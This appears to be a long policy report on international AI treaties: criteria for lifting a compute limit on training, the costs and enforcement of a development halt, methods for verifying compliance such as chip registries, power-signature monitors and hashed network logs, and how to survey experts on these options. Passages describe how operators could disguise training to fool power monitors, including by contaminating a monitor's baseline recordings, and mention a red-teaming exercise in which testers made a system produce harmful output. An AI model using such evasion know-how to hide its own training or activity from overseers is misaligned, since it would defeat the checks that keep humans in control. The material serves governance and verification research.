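Treaties rarely specify when they have achieved their purpose and may lapse. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the NPT and the Paris Agreement, and found none that does. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. A limit on AI needs criteria for ending because its supporters usually intend it to be temporary, and keeping it too long would sacrifice large benefits.

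Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which allows a higher compute limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. Both depend on the agreement's purpose. If governments fear losing control of AI, they should wait for evidence that researchers can control more capable systems. If they fear that criminals will misuse it, they should wait for reliable safeguards. If they fear mass unemployment, they need economic plans, and progress in AI safety would not be a reason to relax the limit. Governments that sign for different reasons may agree on the limit at first and then disagree about when to raise it.

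Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether members can tell that they have been met, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. He assumes that governments take AI as seriously as their predecessors took nuclear war in the 1960s, and on that basis gives tracking the danger the most weight and precedent the least. His ratings on the first three criteria are:

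| What would relax the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing written in advance | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events that let a member leave | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

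The rating for an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke warns that a quiet period under the limit may reveal little about the larger models that would follow it. He thinks progress in safety is the only condition that tracks the danger well, but nobody has a good test for it. One team he cites paid testers to make its system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the team opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A government that had raised the limit after the first result would have made a mistake.

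Scher and colleagues list conditions that their agreement might include, such as several years of successful research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), a scientific consensus that the alignment methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible but imprecise, and governments could argue for years over whether a consensus existed. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to be able to last for decades if necessary. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

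Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems capable of helping may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that the systems' research may not be trustworthy. Building more capable systems would bring back the danger the halt was supposed to prevent.

Finke recommends that the limit run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which governments first committed themselves to research and agreed on restrictions later. But Finke would start the restrictions immediately, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

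He would also let members leave with four months' notice, a third of the period in MIRI's draft, mainly in case a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with longer notice the members might lose their lead before they could respond. Without such a rival, he would leave the clause out.

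The two designs differ most in what happens if the United States and China cannot agree. Under MIRI's draft the limit stays, because either country can veto a change. Under Finke's it lapses after five years, or seven if they extend it. A government that thinks extinction is a serious possibility should prefer MIRI's design. A government that suspects its rival of wanting to hold it back would be far more likely to sign Finke's, but its companies could spend the final year preparing to race.

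### Costs, cheating and power

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead, but reply that current models would keep working and specialised research would continue. They also argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a figure many experts have given, is hundreds of times higher than risks that governments already go to great lengths to prevent, for example in nuclear power. This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts the figure and believes that a halt would reduce it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 could reasonably decide that reducing it does not justify decades without better general-purpose AI and any medicines it might help discover.

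Secret work is a more practical difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Just 1,000 of these chips, one per cent of the lower figure, could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues expect satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers to expose large hidden projects, but concede that a few researchers looking for a new method on ordinary computers would be hard to find. Under the draft, a surprise inspection would also need the Council's consent, so China and the United States could each refuse one on their own territory.

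A country that cheated or stayed out could gain a decisive lead while the others waited. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want to deny chips to outsiders and allow attacks as a last resort. But their draft leaves members' chips intact, so a country that openly broke the agreement could use 100,000 H100s to train a model about 850 times over the limit in 100 days. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but it would also end the permitted uses. A less drastic option is for the United States and China to install switches in each other's data centres that would let either disable the other's chips.

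Miotti, now the head of the campaign group ControlAI, gave a different answer in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He argued that building superintelligence is in no country's interest, whoever builds it, because it could overpower every government. If leaders believed this, they would have little reason to cheat, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. But a government that expects to control its own superintelligence will not accept this argument.

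Miotti also pointed out that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because supporters of a halt would need an AI treaty to work better than the NPT has. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the NPT took effect, and the world has survived, but these supporters believe that a single superintelligence could be fatal.

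Governments enforcing a halt would track researchers, supervise data centres and decide what scientists may publish, and they could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because without a halt they expect perhaps one to ten people at a private company to control the most powerful technology ever built, with little public oversight. They would also define the enforcers' powers narrowly and share them among several countries. That answer is reasonable on private power, but it does little for the roughly 190 countries without a seat on the Council. The United States and China would decide what scientists in these countries may study, and could judge for themselves whether to bomb data centres there. The Council would review any attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat could presumably veto a finding against itself.

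All of this assumes that the two governments want a halt, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to one. They describe six stages that could lead to a halt. In the first, the two leaders would promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The second would add secure communication channels, confidential yearly reports on the most important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on limits would begin only in the third. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would fit the second stage, though neither government has presented it as a step towards a halt.

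A gradual approach makes a limit harder to enforce, because methods improve and chips become more widely scattered each year. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years. By the time a limit is agreed, models already in use could also be able to do much of the work of AI research. A treaty would then have to control how people use those models as well as how developers train their successors, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models had not clearly reached that point, but negotiators would have to reassess this for the models that exist when they meet.

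## Checking that states comply

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task of checking a limit on training runs into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that the training a state declares happened as described and followed the rules, and that the state is doing no other large-scale training, either in data centres they know about or in ones they don't. The second part is much harder, because a company can show an inspector a training run but has no simple way to show that there wasn't another.

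Nearly all proposals start with chips. People can easily copy and share data, algorithms and finished models, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method that states could start using almost immediately. Each country reports who owns its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors visit the data centres and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. Cameras and guarded exits make it hard to move chips between visits. New chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

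The chips already in use are the bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, however, and Epoch has matched only 15 per cent of them to particular sites, though it looked only for large ones.

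Chips could eventually report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time the reply, since a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different chip answer instead, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could keep a key safe from a capable government.

### Establishing what the chips are doing

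In one approach, similar to a financial audit, a company logs every job run on its chips, and inspectors confirm enough of the log to show that the unconfirmed chip time would be too little for a banned training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips and the limit is 10²⁴ operations. At the 50 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, a run at the limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours. The data centre has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so to rule out such a run in that month, inspectors must account for more than 96 per cent of them. If the company could spread the run over a year, inspectors would need to account for about 99.7 per cent of the year's chip-hours.

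Inspectors could confirm a logged job by repeating part of it on other computers and comparing the results. This check provides strong evidence, but inspectors would need the company's code and often its closely guarded model weights.

Another method, which needs no code, is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. A chatbot's answers fit through a slow connection, but chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange much more data. Scher and Thiergart think this could be one of the most effective methods if states need verification soon. It would hinder some permitted uses, such as generating video, and developers might learn to train with less communication. The groups would also have to be small, because by the same arithmetic as above, 128 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ run in about three months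 without exchanging data with other groups.

### Tests of electrical monitoring in 2026

Inspectors might also be able to recognise training from the electricity that chips use. The difficulty is telling training apart from inference, the everyday running of a finished model, which most agreements would allow.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the power use of one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from the other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not among its examples. They then disguised the training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent against one disguise, although a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent. Kimpson's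 *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which used readings from the chips' own sensors, reports 98 per cent accuracy in ordinary conditions, but detection fell to 43 per cent against the hardest disguise.

Kimpson took the opposite approach, recording what permitted work looks like on an H200 chip and flagging anything that differed, so inspectors would not have to anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work. His monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

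The monitor's weak point is the initial recordings that set its alarm level. When Kimpson mixed training into these recordings, about 5 per cent was enough to make the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely. The monitor still gave no alarm on permitted work and still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it on either would not have found the fault. An operator who secretly ran a little training during the inspectors' first visit could therefore make the monitor miss this form of training without tampering with it. Kimpson used a single chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the monitor.

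A meter for a whole building would be easier to install. When thousands of chips train a model together, they typically compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this pattern and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

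The study also tested eight ways to disguise training. The best one varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale experiments, these runs also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to achieve the same result. This is encouraging, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms.

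### Looking for undeclared sites

None of these devices helps if the training happens in a building that inspectors don't know about. Satellite images can reveal large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (enough power for about 10,000 H100s) but missed all the smaller ones. The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to reach two possible limits, again assuming 50 per cent utilisation.

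| H100s at the site | What an observer might notice | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site that would be difficult to hide | 3 hours | 117 days |

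Satellites are a reasonable check on a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but a poor one on a limit of 10²⁴. Electricity records are also a poor check on the lower limit, because a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

The estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But a state could divide a training run among several small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

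Whistleblowers and interviews with staff may reveal violations that satellites miss. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, and inspectors could look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well either method would work. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A small site employs fewer people who might talk. National intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, but may be unable to show third parties their evidence without exposing their sources.

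### Protecting secrets during the checks

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to make these checks without exposing a company's or a government's secrets. One uses security features, already present in some AI chips, that keep data private while certifying what program the chip ran. The other uses separate devices on the data centre's network. Both rely on a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data. Any change to the data would almost certainly change the hash, but the hash does not reveal the data.

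With network devices, a check could work as follows:

1. A device computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves the data centre and gives them to the inspectors.
2. The company keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the company sends the matching data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the work and tell the inspectors only whether it followed the rules.

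The United States and China would each worry that the other had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Harack and colleagues see serious obstacles to adding new monitoring functions to the chips. Separate monitoring devices can use older, simpler components that the two sides could make together, perhaps within several months.

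Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a network device of this kind. Optical splitters would give both sides a copy of the outgoing hashes, so the company could confirm that nothing else was leaking to the inspectors. The device would also alter the timing and headers of messages to remove hidden signals. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

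The design has gaps, however. It is meant to stop a company from secretly taking the results of undeclared work out of the data centre, but it does not directly prevent the work itself. It also depends on guards and cameras to ensure there is no other connection. Harack and colleagues list a plan for the neutral data centre among the work researchers still have to do.

### How much a second method adds

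Suppose a state trains a banned model in a declared data centre and disguises its power use. A meter on the building has an 87 per cent chance of detecting the training run, the lowest daily figure in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues. If the company involved also falsifies one in every 1,000 of its records, inspectors who check 3,200 at random have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, by Cankaya and colleagues' calculation.

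If the two methods fail independently, the state escapes only when both fail:

chance of detection = 1 − (0.13 × 0.04) ≈ 99.5 per cent

Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the state trains the model at a secret site instead, where both methods would fail. The table also includes a whistleblower programme, with an assumed 50 per cent chance of exposing the run wherever it takes place.

| Methods in use | Declared site | One-in-five chance of a secret site | Certainly a secret site |
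|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | 87% | 70% | 0% |
| Record checks | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Both | 99.5% | 80% | 0% |
| Both, plus whistleblowers | 99.7% | 90% | 50% |

Whistleblowers add almost nothing to the chance of detection at a declared site, but they add ten percentage points when a secret site is possible. In that case, no improvement to the meter or the record checks could raise the total chance above 80 per cent. Governments should therefore prefer adding a mediocre method that works at secret sites to adding a third excellent one that works only at declared sites.

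A state that understood the system would always choose the secret site. Even then, a 50 per cent chance of detection would be higher than the 32 per cent needed to deter cheating in Gan's version of the two-state race, if the warning came early enough. Supporters of a halt would want a much higher chance of detection.

### What to do when the evidence is unclear

Inspectors would spend much of their time on false alarms. Kimpson's chip gave one in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would give more than 1,100 an hour, though one alarm on one chip is a very rough guide to the true rate. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised alarms together, as they probably would during a large training run. The building meter is more manageable, because at its daily false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, 500 data centres would produce about one false alarm every two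 days.

An alarm should lead first to checks that take little effort, such as repeating the jobs logged for that period, and then to interviews or a visit. Governments would have to decide in advance whether automated checks were enough or whether people should review doubtful cases. They would also need a rule for a state that refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a sign of a violation, as governments do in nuclear non-proliferation, and making it a breach in its own right. Otherwise, a state could hide a violation by keeping inspectors out.

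If doubts remain, inspectors can fall back on having the chips switched off. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to do this whenever the available methods could not give enough assurance, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. This works on any declared chip and needs no new technology. But it could interrupt services that businesses and hospitals depend on, so governments would be reluctant to order it on weak evidence.

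### How soon states could verify an agreement

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published Harack and colleagues' study in July 2025. They made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
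- Future treaties may have to regulate even this secret work in detail.

They examined five families of agreements and judged whether states could verify them in 2025 and after five years of serious effort:

| Family | Example | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
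| Pool resources | Working towards a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limit is that the sender must accept some risk of misuse. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported an understanding on human control of military AI. It probably belongs in the last row, so neither country should expect to be able to check whether the other complies.

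The forecast for data centres rests on cautious assumptions about technology but an optimistic one about politics, because it depends on governments making the effort. If they began now, the five years would end in late 2031. By then, better training methods would let developers build considerably more capable models within any fixed compute limit.

Scher and Thiergart's study carries the date November 2024, though some later papers cite it as 2025. It rates individual methods by how hard they would be to put in place:

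- **High** means that they know of no major technological obstacle.
- **Medium** means that the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.
- **Low** means that the method is especially difficult politically or would require a very difficult technological project.

| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
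| Counting chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Keeping track of key experts | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances and exits | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by the speed of their replies | High | 2–4 years |
| Software licences that let a chip run for a limited time or amount of work | Medium | 1–3 years |
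| Protected areas on chips for private computing | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Tamper-proof devices that monitor or restrict a chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

A method can get a high rating without being good at catching states that cheat. Satellite images are rated highly because governments already have satellites, but Scher and Thiergart say the images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI.

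All the ratings assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and describe the ratings as "preliminary, quick, estimates" in which they mostly have low confidence. Negotiators can use the ratings to see which methods need new technology, but the estimated times are too uncertain to use as a schedule.

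### What each option requires

The options in the earlier sections need very different amounts of verification. The last column of the table applies the findings above to each.

| Option | What states would need to check | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel or incident channel | Whether shared information is accurate | Little formal checking needed, but omissions are hard to detect |
| Certified regulators | Each regulator's laws, staff and decisions | Possible now through audits |
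| Inspection agency | Whether declared training runs match their descriptions | Partly possible now; confidential checks need several years of work |
| Chips for safeguards | Where exported chips are and what they are doing | Location possible now through inspections; use is harder |
| Joint project | What the project does, and whether anyone else exceeds the limit | First part possible now; second part as hard as a halt |
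| Halt to development | The use of nearly every AI chip, and the absence of secret sites | Not yet possible with high confidence |

A halt that also restricted research would need further checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, which are for finding secret projects, monitoring high-risk organisations, checking how declared chips are used or preventing the technology from spreading. Checks on researchers would intrude on many more people's work than chip inspections would.

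When checking a halt, the level of the limit matters as much as the inspectors' methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site too small for satellites to spot could quickly exceed the lowest limit but would need years to exceed the highest. A higher limit would therefore make cheating much easier to detect, but would also permit more powerful models.

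## How to survey experts on these options

Governments and researchers can calculate how long 1,000 chips would take to exceed a compute limit, but not whether China would admit inspectors or the US Senate would ratify a treaty. They ask experts to make those judgements, and the answers depend heavily on which experts they choose and how they word the questions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts took part in late 2025, is a useful model. It did not cover international institutions, but anyone surveying experts about them would face most of the same choices.

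### Decide what to ask

If a survey asks only how promising an inspection agency is, it mixes four separate questions:

| What to ask about | Example | Who can best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Should states create the agency? | People from every region and field, because the answer depends partly on values |
| Effectiveness | If states created it and obeyed its rules, how much would it reduce the risk of catastrophe? | AI researchers and safety specialists |
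| Adoption | How likely is it to start work by 2030? | Diplomats, lawyers and experienced forecasters |
| Compliance | If it starts work, how likely are the US and China to admit its inspectors? | Verification specialists and arms-control lawyers |

Two experts can both rate a halt to AI development 3 out of 5 for different reasons, which the score doesn't show. One may think a halt would work but that nobody will agree to it, while the other expects states to sign and then cheat. Governments should concentrate on persuading leaders if the first expert is right, and invest in verification if the second is.

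Separate answers also let readers compare options. Suppose experts give a halt a 5 per cent chance of adoption and a 50 per cent chance of compliance, and think it would remove 80 per cent of the risk if states complied. If the halt achieves nothing when states break it, the expected reduction in risk is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2 per cent. An incident channel with corresponding figures of 80, 70 and 5 per cent would achieve 2.8 per cent. But if diplomacy doubled the halt's chance of adoption, the halt's expected reduction would rise to 4 per cent. A powerful government should therefore not treat the probability of adoption as fixed, because its own decision affects that probability.

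Saeri and colleagues asked experts about each risk in two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are, and in the other they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The experts gave competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years in the first scenario and 7 per cent in the second. The difference cannot be credited to an international agreement, because Saeri and colleagues kept the second scenario deliberately vague and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They also did not ask which measures would work, so their study can help a government decide which dangers an institution should address, but not how to rank the institutions.

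A better way to measure effectiveness is to ask experts how likely the same outcome is in two well-defined worlds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did this for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10 per cent if it was rapid. A survey could compare worlds with and without an inspection agency in the same way.

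However, this method can mislead if experts assume that governments would create an agency only after a frightening accident, because they may then judge the world with the agency to be more dangerous. The question should rule out this assumption, for example by specifying that no major AI disaster happens before the agency starts work.

### Choose the experts

Saeri and colleagues accepted people with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Questions at the start of the survey screened out everyone else. The team recruited through emails to people in its own database, nominations by participants, a public sign-up form, and professional networks. It invited 826 people through the database and nominations, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. The response rate for the other two channels can't be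 calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the form or heard about the study.

The panel came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Seventeen were in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Only 12 participants worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies. This mix may be acceptable in a study of technical risks, but it would be a serious weakness in a survey about treaties, because two participants in Africa cannot tell us what African governments would accept.

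Quotas can prevent this. A survey team might want ten people from each combination of four fields (technical AI, diplomacy, law and verification) and the UN's five regional groups. That makes 200 people, which would take about 1,000 invitations at a 20 per cent response rate. Some combinations, such as African specialists in AI verification, may include fewer than ten people. In those cases, the team should report the gap rather than fill the places with more Americans.

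Few people can answer all four kinds of question well. Saeri and colleagues let participants rate the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it, so between 34 and 163 experts were eligible to rate each risk, including 68 for competitive dynamics. A headline saying that "272 experts" gave a particular estimate would therefore be wrong.

Relying on specialists can also distort the results, since people may choose a field because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues partly corrected for this by asking all 272 participants to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that list but 20th in the severity ratings. A survey of institutions could likewise ask everyone about desirability, put the technical questions to specialists and publish both sets of answers.

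### Choose a format

| Format | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Finding missing options and confusing wording | Too few people to show how common a view is |
| Single survey | A quick picture of many people's opinions | Participants never hear each other's arguments |
| Delphi study | Separating real disagreement from misunderstanding | Takes months, and people drop out |
| Real-time Delphi | Reaching busy people in many time zones | Early and late participants see different answers |
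| Policy Delphi | Bringing out the arguments for and against a policy | May not produce a recommendation |
| Forecasting panel | Dated predictions that events can prove right or wrong | Cannot settle what is desirable |
| Negotiated joint statement | Showing what people with different interests will accept in public | Leaves out whatever a signatory refuses to accept |

In an ordinary Delphi study, participants answer in rounds. The study by Saeri and colleagues went as follows:

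1. In September 2025, experts gave their ratings and could explain them. For severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic, which allowed them to express uncertainty.
2. In October, they saw charts of the group's answers and each other's anonymous comments, and could change their ratings.
3. In November, they did the same with the results of the second round.

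In a real-time Delphi, participants can revise their answers at any time until the questionnaire closes, rather than answering in rounds. The Millennium Project, a think tank, used this format for its questionnaire on governing AGI. A policy Delphi is used to find disagreements. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), for example, 29 European experts rated policies for feasibility, desirability and importance, and gave their reasons.

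A forecasting panel can repeat a question later to measure how opinion has changed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* did with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. A joint text has the advantage of coming from identifiable people, but if many governments are involved, it may contain no recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, endorses no policy.

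A combination of methods would work best for these options. Interviews could establish the list of options, a Delphi study could gather expert judgments of their desirability and effectiveness, and a forecasting panel could estimate adoption and compliance.

### The trouble with "agree or disagree"

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), an early survey of AGI governance, used a simpler format. Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 responded. They rated 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Half finished within 11 minutes.

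Participants agreed with almost everything. Only 4.5 per cent of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement, and even the least popular statement had more supporters than opponents. The researchers suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. People can more easily support outside audits of AI models in general than agree on who should carry them out, who should pay and what should happen if a company fails one. The survey also didn't ask participants to give reasons or choose between practices. At the end, participants suggested another 50 practices, as many as the survey had listed.

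A similar survey about international institutions would probably find majorities for a scientific panel, an incident channel, an inspection agency and a joint laboratory. Those results would not help a government choose among them if it had only enough diplomats to negotiate one. Asking experts to divide 100 points among the options, or to choose between two at a time, would reveal more about their priorities.

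### Describe each option precisely

Consider this question:

> Given the extreme danger of uncontrolled AGI, do you agree that the world needs a strong international agency, like the IAEA, to keep AI safe?

The opening words lead the expert towards an answer. "Strong" and "like the IAEA" could mean anything from Trager and colleagues' auditors, who never see an AI model, to inspectors opening server racks in a data centre. The question also offers no alternative, so an expert who would prefer an agreement on chips must either agree or appear to want no international coordination.

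A better version describes the agency's members, its powers and what triggers an inspection:

> By the end of 2030, an inspection agency starts work. Its members are the United States, China and at least 20 other states. Members must declare any training run above 10²⁷ operations 60 days in advance. The agency's inspectors may then visit the data centre and check how much computing power the run uses. If a member refuses, the agency tells all the others within a week. It cannot impose penalties. No major AI disaster happens before the agency starts work.
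>
> 1. Would you support or oppose creating this agency?
> 2. How likely is AI to cause more than a million deaths by 2040 if the agency exists and its members obey the rules? How likely is it if no such agency exists?
> 3. How likely is the agency to start work by the end of 2030, with these members and powers?
> 4. If it does, how likely is it that the United States and China will both admit inspectors to every declared run for five years?
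> 5. Which arrangement would you prefer to this one, including any that the survey has left out?

Each question should have a "don't know" option and space for experts to give their reasons. The team could also change one detail for half of the experts, such as lowering the limit to 10²⁴ operations. If the two halves gave similar answers, they were probably reacting to the general idea of an agency rather than to the description.

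Precise wording can exclude closely related events, as a forecasting question from 2026 shows. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell who was a foreign national, so it cut off everyone, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. The government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 by 30 June.

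This did not count as a restriction on release, because the models were already out. The institute was right to apply its own rule, since a forecast is useless if the organisers can change the question afterwards. But many policymakers would have wanted to know about this kind of event. Teams can reduce the problem by also asking a broader question, such as when a government will first restrict access to any AI model, released or not.

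### Combine the answers and report the spread

The average of a panel's answers can be an opinion that nobody on the panel holds. If half of the panel thinks states would almost certainly obey a treaty and half thinks they almost certainly would not, the average is about a 50 per cent chance of compliance.

Means and medians can also differ greatly when the probabilities are small. Suppose nine experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 5 per cent and a tenth puts it at 75 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, but the mean is 12 per cent. Saeri and colleagues used means, and found that 18 of their 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. They present the 10 per cent line as a convenient reference point rather than a real boundary. Some of the 18 risks might have fallen below it if the team had used medians.

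The choice of panel and wording matters at least as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave at most a one-in-four chance of AI causing an event by 2031 that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone. Their definition of catastrophe used the same financial threshold but a death threshold of more than a million. It also included harms such as the global collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the gap. Quoting either figure as "what experts think" would mislead readers.

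A report should show both how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree with each other, because a median alone shows neither. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts from a panel of 339 experts.

Claims of consensus need a definition too. For ratings of who was vulnerable to a risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Their main text also requires more than 60 per cent of experts to choose the median itself, but their supplement puts this figure at more than 50 per cent. The difference could decide a result. Suppose 100 experts rate the desirability of an inspection agency:

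| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 | 0 | 20 | 55 | 17 |

The median is 4, and 92 experts are within one point of it. Because 55 chose the median, this is a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's. If the eight who chose 1 were the only Chinese participants, the consensus would be of little use to someone planning an agency that China must join. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) points out more generally that a purely numerical definition of consensus can suppress dissent. Reports should therefore break down the answers by country and profession, and explain the minority's reasons.

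### How surveys fail

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leading premise | Support falls when the introduction is neutral | Give half of the experts a neutral version |
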